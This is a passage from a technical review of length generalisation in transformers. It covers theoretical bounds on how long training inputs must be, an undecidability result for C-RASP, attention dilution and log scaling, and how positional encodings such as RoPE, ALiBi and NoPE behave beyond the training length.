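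Without a value for N₀, no failed experiment can contradict the theorem. If a model trained on strings of up to 50 symbols fails at 100, N₀ for that task may be higher than 50. Predicting that the model will succeed at 100 therefore requires assuming that 50 is long enough, and only experiments can support that assumption.

### Complete data and perfect training

The learner receives every short input and fits them all exactly, whereas real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs. The theorem has no counterpart to the diversity condition of Zhou and colleagues because the learner always has the short inputs that expose a shortcut, such as stopping after a fixed number of tokens.

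Huang and colleagues set out to study what the architecture contributes, and they leave sampling and training dynamics to later work. They note that guarantees for gradient descent on deep networks are notoriously difficult to prove. Standard learning theory is little help, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

This is a reasonable defence of the idealisation, but the theorem still gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find a low-penalty solution, or any solution at all. It is therefore compatible with the runs of Altabaa and colleagues in which small transformers could not even fit 8-bit parity.

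### A penalty that ordinary training does not use

Ordinary training does not minimise this penalty either, though some of the penalty's terms have rough counterparts in practice. Weight decay, a common training setting, keeps the weights small. Huang and colleagues tried simpler architectures first in their experiments, which resembles the penalty on layers and heads. But standard training has no explicit penalty on distance.

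They reply that random starting weights already keep the distance term small. At the start of training, the average value of each b(d)² is about 1 divided by the width. A window of n positions therefore contributes about n divided by the width, which stays constant if the width grows in proportion to n. The calculation makes it plausible that b(d) stays small at distances that never occur in training, because fitting the training data doesn't require changing it. However, the proof covers only the starting weights, and the weights at unseen distances could still change as a side effect of learning something else.

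Huang and colleagues also conjecture that a guarantee, possibly a weaker one, would still hold without the distance term. They give a heuristic argument but no proof.

### Attention scaled by the logarithm of length

In the theorem's model of a transformer, the network multiplies every attention score by the logarithm of the input length before applying softmax, which standard transformers do not do. Without this scaling, an attention head spreads its weight more thinly as the input grows. If one position scores 9.2 higher than all the others, it gets 99% of the weight among 100 positions, 50% among 10,000 and only 1% among a million. With the scaling, a score advantage of 2 before multiplication keeps the weight at 99% or more at every length from 100 upwards.

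Huang and colleagues justify the scaling by citing earlier theoretical work, which found that attention needs it to pick out a few positions at any length. The scaling makes little difference over the range of lengths in their experiments. A fixed advantage that gives one position 99% of the weight among 50 positions still gives it 97% among 150. But the theorem covers all lengths, and its claim is less secure for a standard transformer.

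Some of their other simplifications look less serious. They leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers, but explain how to include it. They also let the feed-forward network use an exact step function so that it can compare two counts at any length. Ordinary networks can closely approximate a step function.

The theorem does not cover RoPE or ALiBi, and extending it to them is an open problem. It also assumes a fixed set of tokens. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves an analogous theorem for vocabularies that grow with the input, again by showing that the learner can pass through only finitely many algorithms.

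### Failure outside the class

The theorem does not imply that the learner fails on every task outside the class. Statement 2 must be false for such a task, but it could be false only because the penalty grows without limit, while T(n) remains correct up to length n. For example, copying arbitrary strings is outside the class, but the theorem does not rule out that a learner trained on strings of up to 50 tokens could copy strings of 100.

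Huang and colleagues reply with a second theorem, which replaces the training length of n/2 with any function of n that grows without limit and never exceeds n, such as log n. For every such function, however slowly it grows, the learner eventually generalises on any task inside the class. If a task is outside the class, at least one of these functions makes the learner fail at infinitely many n.

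If f is outside the class, the penalty needed to compute it correctly throughout the window grows without limit as the window gets larger. But for any training length k, a bounded penalty is enough to fit all inputs up to that length, whatever the size of the window. The proof therefore constructs this schedule by picking, for each k, a window so large that no transformer with about that penalty can be correct throughout it. The learner trains only on inputs up to length k, so it selects a low-penalty transformer, which fails somewhere in the window.

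The window may have to be enormous compared with k, and the proof does not establish how large. For tasks outside the class, the theorem therefore gives no firm prediction about a test at two or three times the training length. Failures at those lengths, such as those Huang and colleagues found for copying with repeated tokens, are consistent with the theory but not implied by it.

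## Proofs about how long the training inputs must be

The limit theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees that some training length is long enough, but does not give that length. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to calculate it. The key quantity is the length complexity of a set of rules, which is the smallest n such that any two different rules in the set disagree on at least one string of up to n symbols. A learner that knows the correct answer for every string up to that length can eliminate every wrong rule in the set.

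Finite automata are a simple example. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, and its final state determines the answer. In a two-state example from Lin and colleagues, one symbol switches the state and the other leaves it unchanged, so the automaton computes parity. Any two different two-state automata give different answers on some string of length at most 2. The answers for seven strings (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11) are therefore enough to identify the parity automaton among all two-state automata.

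Chen and colleagues show that length 2c − 2 is enough for machines with up to c states. Two such machines have at most 2c states in total, and we can group together the states that no string of up to k symbols can tell apart. At k = 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. Each increase in k splits at least one group until an increase changes nothing, and after that longer strings don't split any group either. With 2c states there can be at most 2c − 2 rounds of splitting, so any two states that can be told apart can be told apart by a string of at most 2c − 2 symbols.

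A learner that picks the smallest automaton would learn parity from seven strings, but the transformers that Huang and colleagues trained on lengths up to 50 failed on it. Length complexity depends on the set of rules the learner chooses from, so a bound for automata doesn't carry over to transformers.

### When a bound can be computed

If the training strings are all shorter than the length complexity of a set of rules, no learner can guarantee success on every rule in the set, because two of the rules would fit the data equally well. Chen and colleagues also prove that a learner that returns the simplest fitting rule needs strings no longer than this.

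If only finitely many rules have a given complexity, their length complexity is finite. But Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute a bound on it for every level of complexity exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class always give the same answers.

Suppose an algorithm can compute a sufficient length for any complexity. Then we can decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length, because if they agree on all of these, they agree on every string. Conversely, suppose an algorithm can decide equivalence. Then it can list all pairs of programs up to a given complexity, discard the equivalent pairs, and, for each remaining pair, search for a string on which the two programs differ. Every search ends, and the length of the longest string found is a sufficient length.

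Context-free grammars, the rewriting rules that define the syntax of most programming languages, have no computable bound on how long the training inputs must be, because no algorithm can decide whether two of them generate the same strings. Gold's learner still eventually finds the right grammar. When there is a computable bound and an upper limit on the complexity of the true rule, a learner can also work out when it has seen enough and stop.

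### Bounds for shallow C-RASP programs

Chen and colleagues computed bounds for two kinds of C-RASP program, which work by counting earlier positions. A one-layer program of the first kind reads a string of n bits and answers "yes" if

a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in absolute value, and a is positive. Majority is the case a = 2, b = 1, d = −1 if a tie counts as "yes", and d = 0 if a tie counts as "no". The length complexity of these programs is O(T²), meaning at most some fixed multiple of T².

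The reason is easiest to see when d is zero, the case Chen and colleagues sketch. Each program then checks whether the share of 1s exceeds the fraction b/a. Two different fractions with denominators up to T are at least 1/T² apart. In strings slightly longer than T², the possible shares of 1s are less than 1/T² apart, so one falls between the two fractions. The two programs disagree on any string with that share.

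The second kind has two layers. At each position, each of K heads in the first layer checks whether the share of 1s so far exceeds that head's threshold. The second layer counts the positions where each head's check succeeded, combines the counts with whole-number weights, and compares the total with a multiple of n. The bound on training length is T raised to a power proportional to K. If that power were K, the bound for T = 10 would be 100 with two heads and a million with six. Chen and colleagues have no matching lower bound, though they suspect that growth of about T^K is unavoidable when K is small compared with T.

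The proof treats a string as a path on a graph, with the position on one axis and the number of 1s so far on the other. Each head corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and its count is the number of steps the path spends above the line. If two programs differ anywhere, the set of paths on which they differ has at least a certain minimum size. A path from the middle of that set leaves room for error, so a string of limited length can follow it closely enough that the programs differ on it too.

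The heads in this class can't use constants, so they can't express a condition such as "at most four more opening brackets than closing ones". This excludes some ordinary tasks. For example, Lin and colleagues prove that no program in the class recognises Dyck-1 with a fixed limit on nesting depth, although an unrestricted two-layer C-RASP program can.

### Replacing a long input with a short one

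In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee take two Limit Transformers, f and g, that agree on every input up to length N. Given a much longer input x, they construct a short input z on which each network gives almost the same output as on x. Then f(x) ≈ f(z), f(z) ≈ g(z) and g(z) ≈ g(x), so f and g nearly agree on x.

If a one-layer network uses no positions and attends equally to all tokens, its output depends only on the last token and on each token's share of the input. For example, an input of a million tokens, 30% "a" and 70% "b", that ends in "b" gives exactly the same output as a string of three a's and seven b's that also ends in "b". A short string can't match most proportions exactly, so the guarantee allows a small error ε.

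For one-layer networks at fixed precision, the sufficient length is at most a constant times the larger of these two quantities:

2^(p/γ)  and  L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²

In the second quantity, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position vectors, |Σ| is the number of different tokens and τ is the range of the local relations. Halving the permitted error multiplies this quantity by 4, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128.

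The first quantity comes from rounding. Here p is the number of bits and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. Because the model multiplies scores by the logarithm of the length N, a token whose score is γ below the highest gets N^(−γ) times as much weight as a top-scoring token. Once this ratio falls to 2^(−p), it rounds to zero, and only the top-scoring tokens count. With 8 bits, this happens at 256 tokens if γ is 1, but at about 4.3 billion if γ is ¼. Izzo and colleagues note that in practice attention may become this selective at much shorter lengths, and they saw nearly that pattern in a trained model.

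They also bound the average error on random strings, but this bound holds only if the long strings resemble the short ones. If short strings use only some of the tokens and long strings use only the others, no training length is enough, because the switch from one set of tokens to the other could occur at any length.

Two-layer networks are harder to analyse because the second layer receives mixtures of tokens instead of separate ones. The short input must roughly preserve both the local sequences of tokens and the proportions of tokens at each point in the string. Izzo and colleagues prove that random blocks cut from the long input can do this. The resulting bound on training length grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

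In their experiments, the test error of transformers with one or two layers rose with length and then levelled off. Longer training strings lowered this plateau. The plateau was higher when the target function had a longer period, larger weights or, in the two-layer task, more tokens. The bounds predict these trends, but the experiments don't test whether the bounds are close to the training lengths actually needed.

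### Why no formula covers all two-layer programs

Chen and colleagues left open whether C-RASP in general has a computable bound. In a 2026 ICML paper, Lin and colleagues proved that it has none, even for programs with only two layers. Their proof relies on a theorem, whose proof Yuri Matiyasevich completed, that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whether it has a whole-number solution. Lin and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that answers "yes" to some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

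The first step is to break the equation into small equations of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z. For example, x · y + 3 = z becomes x · y = u, v = 3 and u + v = z.

Next, each small equation becomes a set of strings in which the number of times a variable's symbol occurs is that variable's value. For x = 3, the only string is "x x x". For x + y = z, the program checks that the counts of x and y add up to the count of z.

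Multiplication needs more care, because C-RASP counts from the start of the string and can't simply measure one block. The solution is to add two bookkeeping symbols, written here as Z and Y. The string for 2 · 3 = 6 starts with two x's and then repeats the block "z z y Z Z Y" three times. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program checks the running counts at every y and Y:

| Point in the string | x so far | z so far | Z so far | z minus Z | Must equal |
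|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | number of x's |
| First Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second y | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | number of x's |
| Second Y | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The capital Z's bring the difference back to zero after each block, so every block must contain as many z's as there are x's. Further checks on running counts keep the symbols in the right order.

The third step joins the strings for all the small equations, with separators between them. The program identifies each part by counting separators, and it checks that each variable has the same count in every part that uses it. The combined program therefore accepts a string only if it encodes a solution to the original equation.

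This program is equivalent to one that always answers "no" exactly when the equation has no solution. An algorithm that decided equivalence for C-RASP would therefore decide whether any such polynomial equation has a solution, which is impossible. Chen and colleagues' result then implies that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program. The length complexity is finite for each size but grows faster than any computable function.

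Lin and colleagues use the equation x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ to illustrate the problem. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers is x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481. An accepted string must contain one symbol for each unit of w⁴, so it has more than 10²² symbols. On all shorter strings, a program for this equation that requires positive values gives the same output as a program that rejects every string.

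The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, which apply to narrower classes. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues have no constants. Izzo and colleagues assume that a small change in a network's internal values can cause only a limited change in its output. Lin and colleagues think this assumption explains the difference, because the construction has to test for exact equality. In a string of a million symbols, one extra z changes the proportions by only about a millionth but must reverse the answer.

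The result is about the worst case over a whole class, so it doesn't show that any particular task needs long training strings. Majority is in the same class, and small transformers trained on it with strings of up to 50 symbols can handle strings of 150. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on regular languages with strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on languages that have C-RASP programs and fell with length on the others.

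Lin and colleagues suggest, based on their theorem, that length generalisation may sometimes fail in experiments because the training strings were far too short. That is possible, but the programs used to prove the theorem are built to encode equations and look nothing like the usual test tasks. When a model fails on a familiar task, the theorem alone gives little reason to blame short training strings rather than a failure of training.

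### An exponential bound at fixed precision

The impossibility result applies to transformers that store numbers at fixed precision but don't round the attention weights. If they also round the weights, a computable bound exists. With 8 bits after the binary point, any weight below 1/256 becomes zero, so a head can't spread its attention evenly over more than 256 positions. Such a transformer can count only up to a threshold, so it can't compare two counts that grow without limit.

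Lin and colleagues describe these transformers with a fragment of C-RASP in which programs may add counts and compare the total with a constant, but may not subtract one count from another. They prove that the length complexity is at most exponential in the size of the program by replacing counting with nested statements about the past. For example, "at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with another a before it, and another before that". If any string satisfies such a formula, then so does one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. Rewriting the counts can make the formula exponentially longer, so the bound is exponential in the size of the original program.

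No general bound for this class can be better than exponential. A program that accepts only a string of exactly one million a's needs just 20 binary digits for the constant, yet it rejects every shorter string, just as a program that always answers "no" would. Each extra digit roughly doubles the length. This bound differs from the T² bound partly because Chen and colleagues measure a constant by its value, while Lin and colleagues measure it by its number of digits.

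For transformers, the bound is exponential in a polynomial of the precision, width and number of layers. It holds for any number of layers, unlike the bounds for shallow networks. But the class excludes majority, one of the clearest cases where real transformers generalise. It is still unknown whether some natural class between these transformers and C-RASP has manageable bounds.

### Many short strings or fewer long ones

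All these results assume that the learner sees every string up to some length, which is unrealistic even for lengths of 50. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) starts from a C-RASP program and bounds the number of samples that a larger transformer needs to learn it. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn build on that work in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) and bound the number and length of training strings together. They study transformers that round everything to fixed precision and use no positional encoding.

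The main learner that Henry and colleagues study, Guess and Check, picks random settings of the weights until one fits all the training data. It is a simplified model of gradient descent rather than a practical way to train. Gradient descent seems to favour functions that many different settings of the weights produce. If a small transformer can compute a function, many settings of a large transformer's weights also produce it, because many of those weights can vary without affecting the result. The number of samples required therefore depends partly on the size of the small network (the teacher), and not only on the large network being trained (the student).

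The threshold C serves as the length complexity. A transformer of this type behaves like an automaton that can stay in a state or move on, but can never return to a state it has left. For example, an automaton that checks whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared can move to a new state each time it reads a new letter. Henry and colleagues construct one such automaton that tracks the teacher and the student together and enters a special state when their outputs differ. If C is at least the length of this automaton's longest chain of state changes, then a teacher and student that disagree on any string also disagree on one of at most C symbols.

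A random string of length C is unlikely to follow the longest chain to its end. In any state that the automaton can leave, at least one of the s symbols in the alphabet makes it move on, so the chance of moving is at least 1/s per symbol. The chance of C moves within K symbols is then at least

a_C(K) = probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with chance 1/s

Suppose the student fits N random strings of up to K symbols. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on random strings of up to any length M ≥ K is at most

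ρB_δ / (N × a_C(K))

where ρ = s/(s − 1), and B_δ depends on the sizes of the two networks, the precision and δ. If K is below C, then a_C(K) is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of samples.

The table below gives the numbers for an alphabet of two symbols and C = 10. The last two columns are relative to the sample count needed when a_C(K) = 1, and the last one is calculated as if every string were K symbols long.

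| Training length K | a_C(K) | Relative number of strings | Relative number of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | almost 1 | 1.0 | 40 |

Increasing the string length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings required by a factor of about 600, and the total number of symbols by a factor of about 300. Beyond length 25, the strings get longer without becoming much more informative, so the total number of symbols rises again. Henry and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for certain tasks and input distributions, so the trade-off is not just a result of loose estimates.

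They tested the predictions with ordinary gradient-based training on three families of tasks: detecting at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, detecting whether all k letters of an alphabet have appeared, and listing the tokens that have followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Tasks with larger k needed longer training strings and more of them. In tests on strings five times the training length, using longer training strings often greatly reduced how many were needed.

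The student's size had little effect, although the bound implies it should matter. Henry and colleagues kept only the runs with perfect accuracy on the training data. This matches the theorem's assumption, but it means the results don't show how often training reaches such a solution.

None of this gives a practical training length, because the theorem's value of C for a real network is enormous. One of the two formulas for C raises the number of values the number format can represent to the power of the head width plus one. With 8-bit numbers and heads of width 4, that is 256⁵, or about a trillion, which is then multiplied by the network's depth and width. The other formula doesn't depend on head width but still has a large constant that depends on precision.

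A better proof could not remove this problem entirely. Henry and colleagues prove that any bound on the longest chain must grow at least in proportion to both the number of layers and the number of representable values, and a 32-bit format has about 4 billion values. They suggest that training with very low-precision numbers might bring the bounds into a realistic range. Local attention makes the bounds worse. With two symbols, two layers and a window of two tokens, the guaranteed chance of moving on falls from 1/2 to 1/32 per symbol.

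## What positional encodings and softmax attention do beyond the training length

When an input is longer than any in training, an attention head divides its attention among more tokens, and some of those tokens are at positions or distances that never occurred in training. Either change can make a trained model fail on a task that transformers can solve at every length.

### Attention dilution

Suppose a head has to pick out one token among n, and that token's score exceeds every other score by D. Its weight is then

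e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

If the right token's score exceeds every other token's by D = 5, its attention weight is about 0.75 among n = 50 tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000. At the two longer lengths, the head still gives the right token more weight than any other, but most of its output comes from the other tokens, an effect called attention dilution. Keeping the weight at 0.75 among 1,000 tokens would require a D of about 8, and D would have to keep growing with the logarithm of n. A trained network's scores are bounded, so D can't grow indefinitely, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) therefore calls this dispersion inevitable.

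Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, measured dilution in a single attention head trained on strings of 8 to 16 tokens to return the token a fixed number of places before the last one. With RoPE and a target three places back, the attention weight on the target at length L was close to 1/(1 + 0.0096(L − 1)), which gives 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. This decline is gradual, so dilution alone should reduce accuracy slowly rather than cause a sudden collapse.

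### Scaling scores with the logarithm of length

The obvious remedy is to multiply every score by log n, as Huang and colleagues do in their theorem. An advantage of a before scaling then gives the target a weight of

n^a / (n^a + n − 1)

If a is above 1, the weight tends to 1 as the input grows, and if a is below 1, it tends to 0. In the example above, a = 1.28 gives the same weight of 0.75 at n = 50, but the weight rises to 0.87 at n = 1,000 instead of falling to 0.13.

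Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove that log n is the right rate of growth in a simplified model. Every token has similarity 1 to itself and the same similarity ρ to every other token, and each score is γ log n times the similarity. If γ is below a threshold of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ is one half, attention spreads almost evenly and its outputs all converge on the same vector. If γ is above the threshold, each token attends only to itself, so no information moves between positions.

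*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a different rate by assuming that the keys are scattered at random over a sphere in d dimensions. A longer input then contains more keys very close to the query, and the multiplier has to grow like n^(2/(d − 1)) to separate them. In models with random Gaussian scores, it has to grow like the square root of log n. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the right scaling depends on how the competing scores are distributed, and there is no reason to expect that distribution to be the same for every head. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a single factor for all heads is not enough.

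In practice, log scaling helps, but not always enough. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) found that models trained with log scaling from the start generalised to longer inputs better than ordinary models, and that adding it to pretrained models helped somewhat. In an ablation from *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a model without scaling was poor at finding a planted fact in long inputs. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.5 helped, and multiplying them by a factor that grew with the logarithm of position helped more.

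*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) compares log scaling with a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The sparse method scored 96.4% on reversing strings four times the training length, while ordinary softmax scored 0%. Log scaling did well on copying but poorly on reversal. Attending only to the top-scoring token would remove dilution, but it makes accuracy worse whenever the wrong token has the top score. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the cause of failures to find a document in a large collection. It also tests adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head with no strong match outputs very little.

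Besides becoming diluted, attention can concentrate on the wrong part of a longer input. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 345 million parameters on inputs of about 8,000 tokens (8K). Two of the designs, NSA and HiLS, split the input into blocks and let each token attend to only a few of them. In both, the spread of attention hardly changed between 8K and 64K tokens. Yet at 128K tokens, HiLS found a planted fact in every test and NSA in only 9%. As inputs got longer, NSA ranked a block containing the fact first much less often.

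### Two early comparisons of positional encodings

Positional information helps determine where attention goes. In *Train Short, Test Long* (2022), Ofir Press, Noah Smith and Mike Lewis introduced ALiBi, a way of encoding position. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with ALiBi on inputs of 1,024 tokens and tested it on inputs of 2,048. It predicted the next token as well as a model trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens with sinusoidal position vectors, which come from a fixed formula and are not learned.

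Predicting ordinary text depends mostly on recent words, so it is a weak test of whether a model can use distant ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead trained models of about 100 million parameters from scratch on ten reasoning and arithmetic tasks. They compared NoPE, sinusoidal APE, RoPE, ALiBi and the T5 language model's scheme, which learns a separate adjustment for each range of distances. NoPE did best overall, and T5's scheme did best among the explicit encodings. RoPE, already a common choice in large language models, did poorly.

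These results are now old. Later work has complicated the ranking but also explained much of it through the different ways the schemes fail.

### APE and untrained vectors

A learned position vector is trained only when its position occurs in the training data. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, positions after the 16th never occurred, so their vectors kept their random starting values, or shrank towards zero when weight decay was on. Accuracy was 100% at the training lengths and about 7% beyond them, compared with 5% for guessing. Stretching the trained vectors over a longer range, or reusing the last one, did not help.

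A larger model, with two layers and four heads, had to shift a whole string by three places. Its per-token accuracy at length 48 was 37%, close to 16/48, the share of positions that had occurred in training. The model still worked at those positions but performed at about chance level at the rest.

Random offsets, which Huang and colleagues used, avoid this failure by training every vector. Sinusoidal vectors also avoid it, since the formula defines a vector at every position. But those vectors are not necessarily useful, and sinusoidal models also get worse with length, though more gradually.

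### RoPE and unseen rotations

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. With 64 numbers per query or key and the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per position, completing a circle about every 6 tokens, and the slowest turns by about 0.00013 radians. If the training length is 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair turns through only about 63° in training. At twice that distance it reaches 125°, an angle that never occurred in training. The cosine that enters the attention score falls from 0.46 to −0.58, so the pair can lower the score of a distant match instead of raising it.

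Hu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the positional encoding in HiLS. One alternative, HoPE, keeps RoPE's fast rotations and removes the slow ones. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model retrieved a single planted fact.

| Encoding | 8K (trained) | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NoPE | 99 | 92 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
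| T5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 |
| HoPE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

When the model had to tell several similar facts apart, T5's scheme fell to 66% at 512K tokens, while HoPE stayed at 91%. But HoPE doesn't work at long lengths in every architecture. With ordinary full attention, it scored 75% on the single-fact test at 32K tokens and 0% at 128K.

YaRN slows the rotations at test time, so that longer distances produce angles the model saw in training. It raised an ordinary RoPE model's score from 0% to 99% at 16K and to 44% at 128K, with no further training. YaRN also sharpens attention, so the gain can't be attributed to the angles alone, and the comparison with HoPE is better evidence of their effect.

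RoPE collapsed here, although it did well in the small experiment. Singh and colleagues prove that a RoPE head that gives its highest score to the token three places back does so at every length, provided that no newly available distance scores higher. That condition held in all their runs, which stopped at 48 tokens. Over thousands of tokens, the slow rotations can make a new distance score higher.

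### What RoPE can express

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that RoPE provides periodic relations only in a special version, where every rotation repeats after a whole number of positions. Theorists have often treated RoPE in general as a source of such relations, since rotations repeat. With the special version, a fixed-precision transformer can recognise exactly the languages definable by two kinds of statement: that a symbol with some property occurs earlier, and that a position leaves a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. It can therefore recognise strings of even length, but it can't compute parity because it has no access to remainders for the number of 1s.

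Standard RoPE never repeats in this way, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. It instead lets a head look back a fixed number of places, up to a limited length. If a head uses only the fastest rotation, 1 radian per position, to attend to the previous token, the token 44 places before that target gets 99.98% of the target's score, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. Using several speeds breaks most such near-ties, but as the input grows, the gap between the target's score and the next highest eventually becomes too small to resolve at fixed precision.

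Classifiers were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500, and the result recorded was the longest length to which accuracy stayed perfect. Periodic RoPE reached 500 both on recognising strings of even length and on recognising repetitions of "ab". Standard RoPE did not generalise perfectly on either task at any rotation setting tested. Periodic sinusoidal vectors can express the same languages as periodic RoPE, but training did not find the solution.

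For rules about order, the best encoding varied. For "the last symbol is a", which requires looking one step back, RoPE beat NoPE at six of seven settings. For "the first symbol is a", NoPE stayed perfect up to an average length of 470, compared with 147 to 403 for RoPE. For "contains ab", which combines the two skills, NoPE stayed perfect up to 93, compared with 46 to 62 for RoPE. RoPE makes it easier to find a nearby symbol and harder to use a distant one whose exact position doesn't matter.

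### ALiBi and the recent past

ALiBi's penalty grows linearly with distance, by r per token. If r is 0.5 and scores are otherwise equal, a token 20 places back gets about 1/22,000 of the current token's weight, and the weights sum to at most 2.54 times the current token's weight, however long the input is. Distant tokens therefore barely dilute the head's attention to nearby ones, but the head can hardly use them either. ALiBi gives its heads different values of r, so some attend further back than others.

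This explains both early results. A model that mostly reads recent text is barely affected when the text gets longer, but it does badly when the answer is far away. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* relates ALiBi to the theory in the same way, as equivalent to adding local relations to C-RASP.

ALiBi's penalty always grows with distance, so position alone can only make a head favour the current token. In tests by Singh and colleagues, a single ALiBi head returned the previous token with 97% accuracy at three times the training length, apparently by using token content to suppress the current token. Accuracy for the token two places back was 11 to 13%.

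### How NoPE infers position

NoPE can recover positions from the attention weight on the start token, just as a transformer recovers a count. If attention is spread equally over all tokens so far, this weight is 1/i at position i. It falls from 0.0200 at position 50 to 0.0196 at position 51, but between positions 1,000 and 1,001 it changes by only about a millionth. A network trained on 50 tokens has never received a value below 0.02, so NoPE can encounter unfamiliar positions too.

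Hu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read a token's absolute position from a model's internal vectors. The probes improved on a constant guess by 47% for NoPE and 15% for HoPE. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, token positions became easier to read from the NoPE model, and its average retrieval accuracy rose from 82% to 89% at 8K tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128K. The model seems to have learned to rely on positions within the training window, although the evidence is a correlation.

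An input longer than those seen in training contains both new positions and new distances between related tokens. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two by keeping every input at 256 tokens. Their eight-layer models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was 15 to 25 places in training and took other values in the tests. NoPE generalised best and RoPE worst, as Kazemnejad and colleagues also found.

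The RoPE model had never needed to copy across the new distances during training. Unseen rotations can't explain its result, because a 256-token input already contains pairs of tokens at every shorter distance. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the range over which models generalised grew more slowly than the range they trained on.

### Selecting by position or by content

A likely reason is that a head can find its target by looking for either a particular distance or a particular symbol. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods using a pair of matched tasks. In the first, a number gives how many places to jump back, and in the second, a letter identifies which earlier letter to jump to. Both tasks allow up to four jumps, and the researchers trained the same kind of RoPE transformer on each.

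The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs of up to 850 symbols, 53 times the training length, but the number model barely generalised. The extra symbols were in a part of the input that the model did not need to read, so they did not make the tasks harder.

Their theory supports this. In their design for a head that jumps by number, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores is at most 2π²/n². At n = 100 that is about 0.002, far too little to overcome dilution. The head that matches letters keeps a much larger gap if its rotation is slow enough, and with no rotation the gap does not shrink. The bounds apply to designs with a single rotation speed, so they don't establish that every RoPE head has this weakness. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, tested without step-by-step reasoning, showed the same difference on single jumps.

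### Transferring a positional rule to longer inputs

If a head relies on position alone, it is possible to work out without training a transformer whether its rule will survive on longer inputs. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, do this in three steps:

1. They choose a positional encoding and fit a table of attention scores, called a kernel, that picks the right target at every position of a short input. The scores depend only on positions.
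2. They keep the fitted parameters and compute the same kernel for a longer input.
3. They count the share of the new positions at which the correct target still has the highest score. This share, written α, runs from 0 to 1.

In the previous-token task, the target is always one position back. A RoPE kernel fitted at length 16 peaks at distance 1, and it still does at length 32, so all the new positions attend correctly and α is 1.

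In copying by position, the second half of the input has to reproduce the first half, so each target is 8 places back at length 16 and 16 places back at length 32. A kernel fitted at length 16 peaks at distance 8. At length 32, position 20 therefore attends to position 12 instead of position 4. The other new positions also attend 8 places back instead of 16, so α is 0.

Han and colleagues prove more generally that if a kernel depends only on distance and has a single peak, α tends to 1 exactly when the required distance equals the peak distance at all but a vanishing share of the new positions. The single-peak condition is necessary because a kernel that always rises with distance has no peak, yet it selects the first token at every length. RoPE can produce such a kernel over the lengths they studied, but the fitting step doesn't yield it. On the first-token task, α with RoPE falls from 0.80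 at length 30 to 0.04 at length 512.

Learned absolute vectors have the opposite pattern when all positions beyond the training length share the last vector. The model can still attend to a fixed position, such as the first, but it cannot find the previous token. Neither kind of encoding works for a distance that grows with the input.

The experiments used five encodings, seven tasks, three model sizes, five test lengths and five random seeds, which makes 2,625 measurements. The models trained on lengths up to 20. Here are some of the results at length 60:

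| Encoding and target | α | Accuracy, 1 layer and 1 head | Accuracy, 2 layers and 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, previous token | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| RoPE, copying | 0 | 10% | 14% |
| Learned APE, first token | 1 | 100% | 100% |
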